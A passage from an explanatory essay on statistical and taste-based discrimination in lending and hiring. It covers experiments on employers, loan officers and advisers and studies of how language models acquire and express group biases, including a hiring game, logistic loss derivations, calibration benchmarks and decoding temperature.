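Lenders can recover some of the missing information from rejected applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. A lender could also approve a small random sample of the people he would normally refuse, but he would lose money on them if his belief was right. Statisticians describe this as a choice between exploration (trying an uncertain option to learn about it) and exploitation (choosing whatever has worked best so far).

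### A hiring game with invented groups

People often explore too little. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* found that a rewarding first encounter can discourage human participants from trying alternatives that are just as good or better. They may then come to believe in group differences that don't exist.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists designed to study this in people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and one member of each group applies. The player picks one, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The player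 never learns how the other three would have done, so the labels are selective. The player also isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

The jobs fall into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. To measure how far a player steers groups into different classes, Wu and colleagues calculated a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

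Entropy measures how widely a group's jobs are spread. It is 2 if the group's members are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they all work in one. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, for complete segregation. Random choices score about 0.25 because 40 hires are never spread perfectly evenly.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
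| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before answering | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Wu and colleagues found that newer and larger models sorted the groups more in each model family they compared. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotyped answers, tended to do worse in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from earlier rounds, so a single success with a Tufa doctor has more influence on the next choice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the trend has continued.

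These patterns came mostly from the game rather than from the training text. Which groups ended up as doctors or janitors varied between runs about as much as it did for human players. Wu and colleagues also asked the models to fill single vacancies without feedback and found little sorting, with scores between 0.03 and 0.23. They compared these scores with the random benchmark of 0.25, but that benchmark applies to 40 hires. Each of these scores was based on 400 hires, for which random choices spread evenly over the groups would score only about 0.02, so some models seem to have had slight preferences at the start. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had the highest of these scores and the most similar assignments from run to run.

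The models lost no points by sorting the groups. With a 90% success rate for everyone, any strategy earns 36 points on average, so a player who sticks with the first group that succeeds does as well as one who tries them all. To see whether the models would learn about real differences, Wu and colleagues ran a version in which each group had a 90% success rate in one class of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the game to 80 rounds made no difference. But the task was hard, since even a player who divided 80 rounds evenly would see only five results for each group in each class and would identify the best group about 40% of the time.

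When everyone's success rate was only 10%, most models sorted the groups less, presumably because repeated failures led them to try other groups. More information about the applicants also reduced sorting. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This resembles Phelps's prediction that better information shrinks a group gap, but the researchers assigned these details at random, so the models may simply have had more features to link to their early successes.

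### Paying for variety

The most effective remedy was a variety bonus of 1 point for the first person hired from a group in a class of jobs, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Almost all the models then sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people who received the same bonus, although Gemini still sorted them noticeably. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, worked less well. Since all applicants were equally likely to succeed, the bonus alone determined which choice scored best. The result therefore shows that models will spread jobs across groups when their instructions include a reward for it, but not that they will explore in order to learn. When Wu and colleagues made each group best suited to one class of jobs, the same bonus led models to make fewer successful hires.

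In both the game and Arrow's loop, early decisions limit what the decision-maker later sees, but the game's applicants don't respond to how the player treats them. A Weki has a 90% chance of succeeding as a doctor even if the player has never hired a Weki doctor, so the player could correct a low opinion of the Weki by hiring a few. In Arrow's market, an employer who hired a few members of group B would find that they had not trained, and his low opinion would seem justified. To get them to train, he would need to offer a better standard that they knew about in advance and could rely on. Coate and Loury think a firm might do this with its own staff by experimenting with its promotion standards.

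The models in the game also needed a record of earlier rounds, which the conversation provided. An ordinary audit gives them no such record, so this kind of exploration can't explain the gaps in its results. Exploration could affect a hiring assistant that keeps notes on how previous recruits performed.

The training text mattered more with real groups. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted the groups strongly, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but this time they assigned each group to largely the same jobs in every run.

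## When beliefs about a group are false

In Coate and Loury's market, employers' beliefs are accurate, even though the employers' own decisions created the differences between the groups. The lender who refuses everyone in group B does so because he underestimates how many would repay. He applies Phelps's formula correctly but with a false average, so his estimates for the group are too low. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, allow for mistakes about the groups' averages, how much their members vary, or how reliable their signals are.

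Economists have seldom looked for false beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether dislike or inference explained the unequal treatment, but only seven tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate.

### Where false beliefs come from

People can form a false belief about a group without any ill will towards it. Suppose a hundred branch managers each make ten loans to members of a group in which 10% of borrowers default. By chance, about seven of the managers will see three or more defaults. If they then stop lending to the group, nothing will correct their overestimate of its default rate.

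A lender can also misjudge his applicants by relying on accurate averages for the whole population. Suppose women in a town average 56 on his scale of capacity to repay and men average 60, but many women with weak finances expect a refusal and don't apply. The women who do apply may then average 60 as well, and the lender underestimates them if he assumes they average 56. Bohren and colleagues give a similar example of an employer who knows the population averages but not that one group's applicants are unusually good.

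People also exaggerate real differences between groups. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains this with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of "representativeness". When people think about a group, they give too much weight to the types that are more common in that group than in the group they compare it with.

Suppose that 10% of borrowers in group B default, compared with 5% in group A. Default is twice as common in B, so it distinguishes B from A, although 90% of B's members repay. A simple version of the model calculates a lender's beliefs about each group by multiplying the true shares of defaulters and repayers by the ratio of each share to the corresponding share in the other group, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The lender believes that 19% of group B and 2.4% of group A default, a gap of almost 17 percentage points instead of the true 5.

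Bordalo and colleagues say that such stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". They expect the distortion to be a particular problem when the groups are similar. The distinctive type may then be rare, as default is here. The stereotype also depends on the comparison. Next to a third group with a default rate of 20%, group B would stand out for repaying. In their model, people also overreact to news that confirms a stereotype and ignore news that contradicts it, so a person may still hold an honestly mistaken belief after hearing the facts.

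### Two lenders who make the same decisions

As in the earlier example, a lender wants a quality of at least 60 and sees a credit score with a reliability of 0.5. This time, the true average quality is 60 in both groups. A lender with accurate beliefs and no prejudice would require a score of 60 from everyone.

A misinformed lender thinks that group B averages only 56. He approves its members if

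0.5·y + 0.5·56 ≥ 60

which means a score of 64 or more. A prejudiced lender knows that group B averages 60, but dislikes its members and lends to them only if he expects a quality of at least 62. His condition is

0.5·y + 0.5·60 ≥ 62

which also means a score of 64 or more. Both lenders approve members of group A from a score of 60, so they give the same answer to every application they could ever receive.

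In general, the score that a lender requires is

[c + d − (1 − r)·b] / r

where c is the normal cut-off, d is the extra quality he demands from people he dislikes, r is the reliability and b is the average he believes the group to have. Lowering b by 4 points has the same effect as raising d by (1 − r)·4, which is 2 points here. Mixtures work too. A lender who believes that group B averages 58 and demands one extra point will also require a score of 64. Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with the indifference curves that economists draw for consumers. A correspondence audit can at best show which curve a decision-maker is on. It can't show where on the curve he is.

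Repayment records alone don't distinguish a prejudiced lender from a misinformed one. A member of group B who just qualifies, with a score of 64, has an expected quality of 62, while a member of group A who just qualifies has an expected quality of 60. A researcher who saw that the barely accepted B borrowers performed better could rule out accurate statistical discrimination. But if she assumed the lender's beliefs were accurate, she would conclude that the lender was prejudiced, and she would be wrong about the misinformed lender.

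Decisions can look accurate even when the beliefs behind them are false. Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who overestimates the difference between two groups but makes allowances for the weaker group when filling junior jobs. At that stage, the overestimate and the allowances may cancel out. He no longer makes allowances when deciding promotions, so his false belief holds the group back.

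### Telling a mistake from a dislike

One way to separate the two lenders is to give them more information of the same kind, so that the signal becomes more reliable.

| Reliability of the signal | Score the misinformed lender requires from B | Score the prejudiced lender requires from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 62 |

As the signal improves, the misinformed lender relies less on his false average, but the prejudiced lender still demands his two extra points. This method reveals the dislike but not whether the other lender's belief was false, since an accurate belief would also lose its influence. Bohren and colleagues also warn that the added information has to come from the same source, such as five customer reviews instead of one. If researchers add a test score to an education record, an evaluator may think the test tells him more about one group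 than the other, and researchers again can't tell whether he is acting on a belief or on dislike.

Researchers can also ask the lenders what they believe. The misinformed lender will put group B's average at 56 and the prejudiced one at 60, and comparing their answers with real records shows who is mistaken. However, people may invent beliefs to justify what they have already decided.

The third method is a belief-correction experiment, in which researchers tell a random half of the decision-makers the true figures. The misinformed lender should lower his requirement from 64 to 60, while the prejudiced lender, who already knew the figures, should leave his unchanged. The result is clearest if the researchers measure both beliefs and decisions afterwards.

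| After the correction | Decisions change | Decisions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs change** | The false belief probably caused part of the gap | Something else caused the gap, such as dislike |
| **Beliefs stay the same** | People may be trying to look fair | The experiment can't tell: people may distrust the figures, or cling to a belief that suits their dislike |

Correcting a false belief about a group's average may change the estimate only slightly when the file is informative. With a reliability of 0.9, raising the believed average by 4 points raises the estimate by 0.4. But the false belief lowered the estimate by no more than 0.4, so a full correction should still remove all of the gap it caused.

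### Correcting employers and loan officers

Bohren and colleagues tried this with 589 online "workers" from the United States and India, who answered 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 participants acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles listing a worker's country, sex and age, along with details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire that person. Employers earned one cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired, minus the wage. The profiles contained almost nothing about ability, so the experiment was close to the case where reliability in Phelps's model is zero and the estimate is the group average. An employer who believed that one group averaged one more correct answer than another should therefore have offered its members about one cent more.

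| Difference | Men minus women | Indians minus Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offers, in cents | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| Correct answers, actual | 3.32 | −0.65 |
| Correct answers, as employers believed | 1.89 | 2.72 |

Without the last row, the employers would seem prejudiced against Americans, who scored at least as well as Indians but received lower offers. They would also seem prejudiced against men, whose lead in pay was much smaller than their lead in scores. The employers' beliefs explain most of both patterns. They wrongly thought that Indians did better, and they underestimated the difference between men and women. Half of the employers could earn a substantial reward for accurate estimates, and their answers were nearly the same as the other half's, which makes it less likely that employers invented beliefs to excuse their offers.

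The researchers then gave the employers the true averages and asked for ten more offers. The premium for Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.07 cents. The penalty for women grew from 1.05 to about 1.69 cents, because the true difference was larger than employers had thought. Accurate information can therefore increase discrimination. Bohren and colleagues didn't measure beliefs again, so they can't rule out that some employers changed their offers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. If the employers had fully accepted the figures, the premium for Indian workers should have disappeared rather than halved.

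Chilean loan officers reacted differently. For a correspondence audit of consumer loans, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Taste*, recruited real people because banks check applicants' identities and would have spotted invented ones. An earlier version of the study describes the procedure. The 404 volunteers were aged 25 to 35, and the men and women had similar incomes, education and credit histories. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer four loan requests, for between $1,500 and $13,500. Volunteers were to email these to officers at different banks, using standard wording and without negotiating. They sent about 1,300 of the 1,616 planned requests.

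Officers approved women 18% less often than men, so if they had approved 50% of the men, they would have approved about 41% of the women. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked the officers about their preferences, including the mix of male and female clients they would ideally have. Officers who preferred men approved women 54% less often than men, while the others treated both sexes alike. Montoya and colleagues estimated that the typical rejection due to discrimination cost the bank $1,785 in profit, which is the kind of sacrifice Becker's theory predicts. The officers who preferred men also discriminated more where a few banks dominated the market, as Becker would have expected.

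In the same survey, a random half of the officers read a correction, which said that official statistics show women repay more reliably than men and that discrimination can be costly. In the published study, the biased officers changed their beliefs but kept discriminating as before. The 2020 version reported that officers who preferred men discriminated more if they had read the message. Both results are evidence against the idea that ignorance of women's repayment rates caused the gap.

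This is good but not conclusive evidence for taste-based discrimination. The message corrected only beliefs about repayment, and an officer might still want more male clients because he expects them to bring the bank more business later. Some officers may also have forgotten the message, which they read about two months before the first requests arrived. The Chilean regulator's records for 2013 to 2016 are a reason not to treat 18% as a settled figure for the whole market. They show practically no difference in approval rates between men and women with similar characteristics, though Montoya and colleagues point out that such records leave out much of what could hide discrimination, including how banks match clients with officers.

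### Financial advice to women

*Gender Differences in Pension Investment* (Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues, 2026) examined four pension funds in northern Italy, where 17% of women and 25% of men chose a plan invested mainly in shares when they joined. The funds' advisers read a description of a 25-year-old client, randomly presented as a man or a woman, and were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a share-based plan to the woman. Based on past returns, women who followed this advice would retire with about 13% less capital. Neither a belief about women nor open dislike of them seems to explain the gap in recommendations. Commissions can't explain it either, because the advisers work for a non-profit, publicly funded service and receive fixed fees.

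The advisers told Curi and colleagues that they saw no meaningful difference between male and female clients in financial knowledge or willingness to take risks. The gap remained after adjusting for these beliefs. Women in the funds' records also didn't have the shorter investment horizons that might have justified safer plans.

The researchers next told half of the advisers that a pilot study had found gender bias in such recommendations. The others read a neutral text about the importance of pension advice. Everyone then advised a second client of the same sex as the first but with a different age and finances. The gap disappeared among the advisers who had learned of the bias and stayed the same among the others. At the end of the survey, the researchers told all the advisers about the bias, and over the next five months the gap in real clients' choices was about 60% smaller than in the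 five months before. The clients hadn't seen the message, and the researchers found no similar drop in earlier years.

The advisers learned about their profession's behaviour, not about women as investors, so this wasn't a belief correction like the one in Chile. Curi and colleagues conclude that the bias was implicit, since someone who openly disliked women would be unlikely to change on hearing that the bias exists. That is plausible, but a person who knows his own preference may also suppress it once he learns that researchers are watching for it. In either case, the advisers' own assessments of the client don't account for the gap, which makes it the closest human counterpart here to a learned prejudice in a language model.

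Inference is the more likely cause of the gender gap in advice at a large German bank. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025), by Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, uses records of about 27,000 meetings between advisers and clients. Advisers recommended the bank's own expensive mixed funds in 76% of meetings with women and 67% of meetings with men. Clients' wealth, risk tolerance and other characteristics explained much of this difference, but about three percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for these and compared clients of the same adviser. Women were also slightly less likely to get a discount on the initial fee.

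The researchers argue that advisers treat a client's sex as a sign of financial sophistication. In surveys, the bank's female clients had less financial knowledge and confidence than its male clients and paid less attention to prices. Asked to guess how clients had done on a seven-question quiz, 331 advisers elsewhere in Germany put the average only slightly higher for men (3.6) than for women (3.4). An adviser who wants to sell a costly fund does better to offer it to someone unlikely to object, so here statistical discrimination benefits the bank at the client's expense.

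If this is right, other signs of sophistication should make a client's sex matter less, as Phelps's model predicts. Results in the study's appendix partly support this. The gender gap in recommendations of the bank's own funds was 4.2 percentage points among clients with below-median wealth and 1.7 among wealthier ones, but being a manager or over 65 made no clear difference to the gap. An earlier version of the study by Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found that women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not. We would expect this if advisers base their offers on the average woman and misjudge those who know more. The evidence is indirect, because the advisers who stated their beliefs were not the ones who held the meetings.

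In Chile, Italy and Germany, women got a worse deal than comparable men. The causes differed, but comparing only the decisions would not have shown this. Different information would probably help in each case. Group statistics should help when a decision-maker has the averages wrong, but they might do nothing at the German bank, where the women surveyed did know less on average. Evidence about the individual client would be more useful there. The Italian advisers needed neither, and changed their recommendations once they knew about the pattern.

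## Does minimising loss on biased text amount to statistical discrimination?

In Phelps's model, a lender uses an applicant's sex because he wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. A language model has no money at stake, but its training also rewards accurate prediction. Zhong, Chen and Liang (2024), in *Gender Bias of LLM in Economics*, argue that the two processes are alike, and that gender bias in models is "a systematic result of their rational processing." Their argument has six steps:

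1. Training adjusts a model so as to make its prediction errors as small as possible.
2. The training text links men with financial competence more than it does women.
3. A model that minimises its errors on this text will therefore use gender as a predictor.
4. When someone asks the model to choose a trader or judge a borrower, its answer draws on that link.
5. Dislike of women plays no part in the process.
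6. The resulting gap is therefore the rational inference that Phelps and Arrow described.

Zhong and colleagues compare the model with an employer who wants the most productive workers. The employer revises his beliefs and training adjusts the model's weights, but if the records favour men, both the employer and the model end up favouring men. The main difference, according to Zhong and colleagues, is that a person can notice the bias and correct it on ethical grounds.

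If the argument held, the economists' theory would apply to language models automatically. The argument describes something that can happen, but it doesn't show that this must happen, or that a model's inference would be about whether borrowers repay rather than what people write about them.

### The logistic model

To prove their point, Zhong and colleagues replace the language model with a much simpler one that screens applicants for a trading job:

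ŷ = σ(w·x + γ·z + b)

Here x stands for features such as education and experience, and z is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The weights w and γ determine how much x and z matter, respectively, and the intercept b sets the general level of the predictions. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability, so ŷ is the estimated chance that the applicant is competent. The label y is 1 if the data describe the applicant as competent and 0 if not. The loss is the same as in pretraining, with the label in place of the next token.

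If γ is positive, a man gets a higher estimate than a woman with the same features. Training changes γ in the direction that lowers the loss, which depends on the slope

∂L/∂γ = (ŷ − y)·z

For a competent man the slope is negative, so training raises γ. For an incompetent woman both factors change sign, so the slope is still negative and training again raises γ. Incompetent men and competent women lower γ. Zhong and colleagues get one case backwards when they write that women whose estimates are too high lower γ, but this error doesn't settle the question.

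They then give two reasons for concluding that γ will be positive, but neither is enough to support that conclusion. They assume that the data label a larger share of men than of women as competent, and they point out that the text mentions more male traders than female ones.

Consider the number of men first. At the lowest loss, the average of (ŷ − y)·z is zero. The intercept makes the average of (ŷ − y) zero as well, and both can be true only if the errors cancel out among men and among women separately. The average estimate for each sex therefore equals the share of that sex labelled competent. Suppose the model has no other features, and the data label 60% of men and 40% of women as competent. Then

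b + γ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

b − γ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

so b is 0 and γ is 0.405. The result is the same for 500 men and 500 women as for 900 men and 100 women. If 60% of both sexes are competent, γ is zero, however many more men there are. Having few women in the data makes the estimate for women less precise but doesn't push it down.

The equation that Zhong and colleagues use has an intercept. Without one, the imbalance would matter. If the data covered 900 men and 100 women, and 60% of each group were competent, a model with no intercept would have to use γ to fit the overall rate of competence. It would then estimate a 58% chance of being competent for men and 42% for women.

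### When gender keeps its weight

A gender gap in the share labelled competent isn't enough either, because other features may explain it. Suppose 80% of experienced applicants and 30% of inexperienced ones are competent, among both men and women. If 60% of men and 20% of women have experience, then 60% of men and 40% of women are competent, as before. But if a model is given each applicant's experience, adding gender doesn't improve its predictions, so γ is zero.

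Now suppose the file records experience correctly for only 80% of applicants. Some applicants whose files show experience don't have it, and this is true of a larger share of the women than of the men, because fewer women have experience. Gender then helps predict who is actually experienced. The table assumes equal numbers of men and women, and its last two rows describe applicants whose files show experience.

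| What the file contains | Men who are competent | Women who are competent | Weight on gender (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gender | 60% | 40% | 0.405 |
| Gender and an unreliable record of experience | 73% | 55% | About 0.3 |
| Gender and a correct record of experience | 80% | 80% | 0 |

This is another form of Phelps's result that the group average counts for more when the signal is noisier. The corrected argument is that a loss-minimising model gives weight to gender if gender helps to predict the label after the model has used everything else in the file. Most real files are incomplete, so gender will often help to some extent. The weight depends on the label and may favour either sex.

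### Leaving gender out

Deleting gender from the data doesn't remove all the information it carried. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) illustrates this with an invented dataset of 50 Black and 50 White defendants, where the task is to predict who will miss a court date. In it, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the White defendants have a criminal record. A linear model that includes race adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk for having a record and 33.0 points for being Black. Without race, the same model adds 70.7 points for a record.

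The extra weight follows from a standard formula:

weight without the group = β + δ·α

where β is the feature's weight when the model includes the group, δ is the group's own weight, and α measures how strongly the feature indicates membership of the group. In the example, 73% of people with a record are Black, compared with 22% of people without one, so α is about 0.505. Multiplying this by 0.330 gives the extra 16.7 points. The record has become a partial proxy for race. White defendants with a record also pay for this, since the model raises their predicted risk too.

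Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a correction that removes this proxy effect and loses less accuracy than banning every suspect variable. The analyst first estimates the model with group membership included, so that the weights on the other features don't pick up its effect. To make predictions, the analyst then sets the group variable to its average for everyone. In Yang and Dobbie's example, this average is 0.5, because half the defendants are Black. The predicted risk is then about 20% for anyone without a record and 74% for anyone with one, whereas omitting race gives 11% and 82%.

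After the correction, Black defendants still have an average predicted risk of 64%, compared with 37% for White defendants, because more of them have records. If the police arrest Black people more readily, the records are misleading, and the correction doesn't fix them. The correction also requires the analyst to use race in the first step. Yang and Dobbie argue that the US Constitution should permit this because the purpose is to prevent unequal treatment, but they note that the prevailing legal view is against it.

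A language model has no single weight on gender that a user could replace with an average. The nearest equivalent would be to submit every file twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and average the two estimates. A man and a woman with otherwise identical files would then get the same estimate. However, this would remove proxy effects only if stating the sex stopped the model from also inferring it from hobbies or job titles.

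### Words instead of repayment

The best support for the idea that minimising loss produces accurate inference is a theorem in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018). It concerns calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 10% of the women with a predicted default risk of 10% do default, and likewise for men. A model's excess loss is the difference between its loss and that of the best possible predictor that knows both the features and the group. The model's average calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of this excess loss, so cutting the excess loss to a hundredth cuts the limit on the error to a tenth. Ordinary training can achieve this without any special instruction to be fair.

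Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt also prove that when a score has low excess loss, people who would repay will generally have worse scores on average if they belong to the group with more defaults. This is the inequality that disturbed Aigner and Cain. So a model that came close to the lowest possible loss on repayment records would behave much like Phelps's lender.

But the guarantee applies only to the label the model learns to predict, which for a language model is the next token. A perfect predictor of text would correctly estimate how likely a passage about a woman's loan is to continue with the words "she repaid it". That probability also depends on what writers choose to mention, so it isn't the probability that she will repay.

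*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that language over-represents unusual events because people take common facts for granted. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news reports mention far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

A little arithmetic shows what such reporting bias would do to the gender gap. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For defaults,

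odds in the text = odds in the world × (rate of reporting defaults / rate of reporting repayments)

Suppose 10% of one group's borrowers and 5% of another's default, and writers are ten times as likely to mention a default as a repayment. Defaults would then make up about 53% and 34% of the outcomes mentioned in the text. A model that repeated these figures would overestimate the risk for both groups and widen the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 18. In the logistic model, however, reporting bias that is the same for both groups changes only the intercept, so the weight on the group stays the same.

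The weight does change if writers treat the sexes differently. Suppose half of male traders and half of female traders are competent, but writers mention three competent men for every two incompetent ones, and two competent women for every three incompetent ones. In the text, 60% of the men and 40% of the women are competent, so γ is again 0.405, although the sexes don't differ. Zhong and colleagues point out that male traders' successes are more widely recorded. That would raise γ only if writers favoured successes over failures more for men than for women.

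If a model applied this pattern to real applicants, it would engage in inaccurate statistical discrimination, because its estimate would fit the text but be wrong about traders. The text may also record decisions by prejudiced employers, and a model could learn the penalty they imposed without sharing their prejudice.

The best reply is that the training text contains statistics and research as well as anecdotes, and that a model needs to distinguish them to predict text well. When asked about default rates, it might therefore draw on the statistics rather than the anecdotes. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found some support for this by asking models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that smaller models amplified reporting bias, but these results suggested that very large models could overcome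 some kinds of it. Colours are much easier to learn about than borrowers, but the study shows that a model need not repeat the frequencies in its text.

### How accurately models estimate risk

Researchers can test directly whether models have learned real probabilities. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 language models descriptions of people from a US Census Bureau survey. Each description listed ten characteristics, including race and sex, and the models had to judge whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared the answers with the survey for 160,000 people.

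The researchers used two main measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is calibration error. They sorted people into bands by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each band with the true share of high earners. An error of 0.2 means the predictions were off by 20 percentage points on average. To get the predictions, the researchers either had the model choose between options A and B and read off the probability of each letter, or had it state a probability as a number.

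| Model | AUC, choosing a letter | Calibration error, choosing a letter | Calibration error, stating a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression on 1.5 million survey records | 0.79 | 0.03 | – |

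The language models in the table ranked people better than the logistic regression did, although they had no survey records to learn from. This is good evidence that pretraining on text teaches models something about real people. But their probabilities were much less accurate than their rankings. When the models answered by choosing a letter, base models gave probabilities too close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, even when the description contained too little information to justify them. Most of the instruction-tuned models gave more accurate probabilities when asked for a number.

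*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar trade-off in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning improved accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in the chat format that the public uses made calibration slightly worse still.

One reason may be that post-training no longer minimises the loss on text. In a common method, developers reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no question, this adds

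(reward for yes − reward for no) / β

to the logarithm of the odds of a yes. If the difference in rewards is the same for men and women, only the general level changes. But if raters mind the refusal of a woman more than the refusal of a man, post-training shifts the gap in women's favour, whatever the model has learned about repayment. The shift would come from the raters' preferences, and Zhong and colleagues' derivation leaves it out. Developers can also reward accurate answers, so post-training need not make estimates worse, as the figures for stated numbers suggest.

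Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, in fields including finance and medicine. The median calibration error across datasets was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Often a model's probabilities for a task were consistently too high or consistently too low, even when it ranked people well. Performance also varied widely between tasks from the same dataset, so a model that predicts borrowers' incomes well may still predict their repayment badly.

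The best recent evidence on credit comes from Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*. They invented a world of companies in which a hidden rule determines which ones default, so they could calculate the exact probability of default for every description. For example, one healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing had a 12.3% risk of default. Sixteen models each saw 25 descriptions with their outcomes and then estimated the risk for new companies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities. In a separate test of two models, estimates of credit risk improved when the prompt contained more examples. So current models can learn about default from outcomes in the prompt, but an ordinary request to judge a loan doesn't include any. Because the borrowers were companies, the experiment can't show what models infer from a person's sex.

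To test for statistical discrimination, we need to know whether the estimates are equally accurate for each group. Cruz and colleagues compared racial groups in the income task. The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than those of Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. The other models didn't have differences as striking, and some base models overestimated Black people's incomes compared with those of other groups. The two models with the largest gaps therefore can't have been making the accurate inference that Aigner and Cain require. They may have learned false averages or a penalty unrelated to income, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

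### From a small lean to a uniform verdict

Even an accurate probability doesn't determine what the user reads, because the software still has to choose an answer. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy decoding is still widely used and commonly available in the interfaces programmers use to access models. Otherwise, the software adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then uses them to draw a token at random. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and temperatures close to zero concentrate them on the most likely token, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

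Suppose the probability of a yes is 52% for a man and 48% for a woman with the same file. The table compares these probabilities with the 78% and 71% in the earlier loan example.

| Temperature | Gap in approvals, starting from 52% and 48% | Gap in approvals, starting from 78% and 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 38 points | 0 points |
| 0 | 100 points | 0 points |

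The size of a group gap in yes-or-no answers is a poor guide to the size of the difference in the underlying estimates, because a small difference in the estimates can change every answer and a larger one can change none.

This alone doesn't distinguish the model from Phelps's lender, who also turned estimates of 61 and 59 into a loan and a refusal. But the lender chooses his cut-off to make money, while greedy decoding between two answers sets it at 50%, whatever a bad loan costs. A lender who breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay would gain nothing from learning that an applicant is slightly more likely to repay than not. He could avoid this problem by asking the model for a probability and applying his own cut-off, as long as the model's probabilities are accurate.

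Models' answers often exaggerate real-world differences. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, gave "engineer" as the occupation in 95.2% of its answers to prompts with male names. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had several models invent workers in 41 occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. The models overstated men's share of male-dominated occupations and women's share of female-dominated ones. A low temperature would produce this pattern, but so could exaggerated probabilities.

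Simple exaggeration of the facts doesn't explain other results. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the characters in more than 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men exceeded that share for only five. A model that reproduced the labour force, or exaggerated its gender imbalances, would not have written about so many women.

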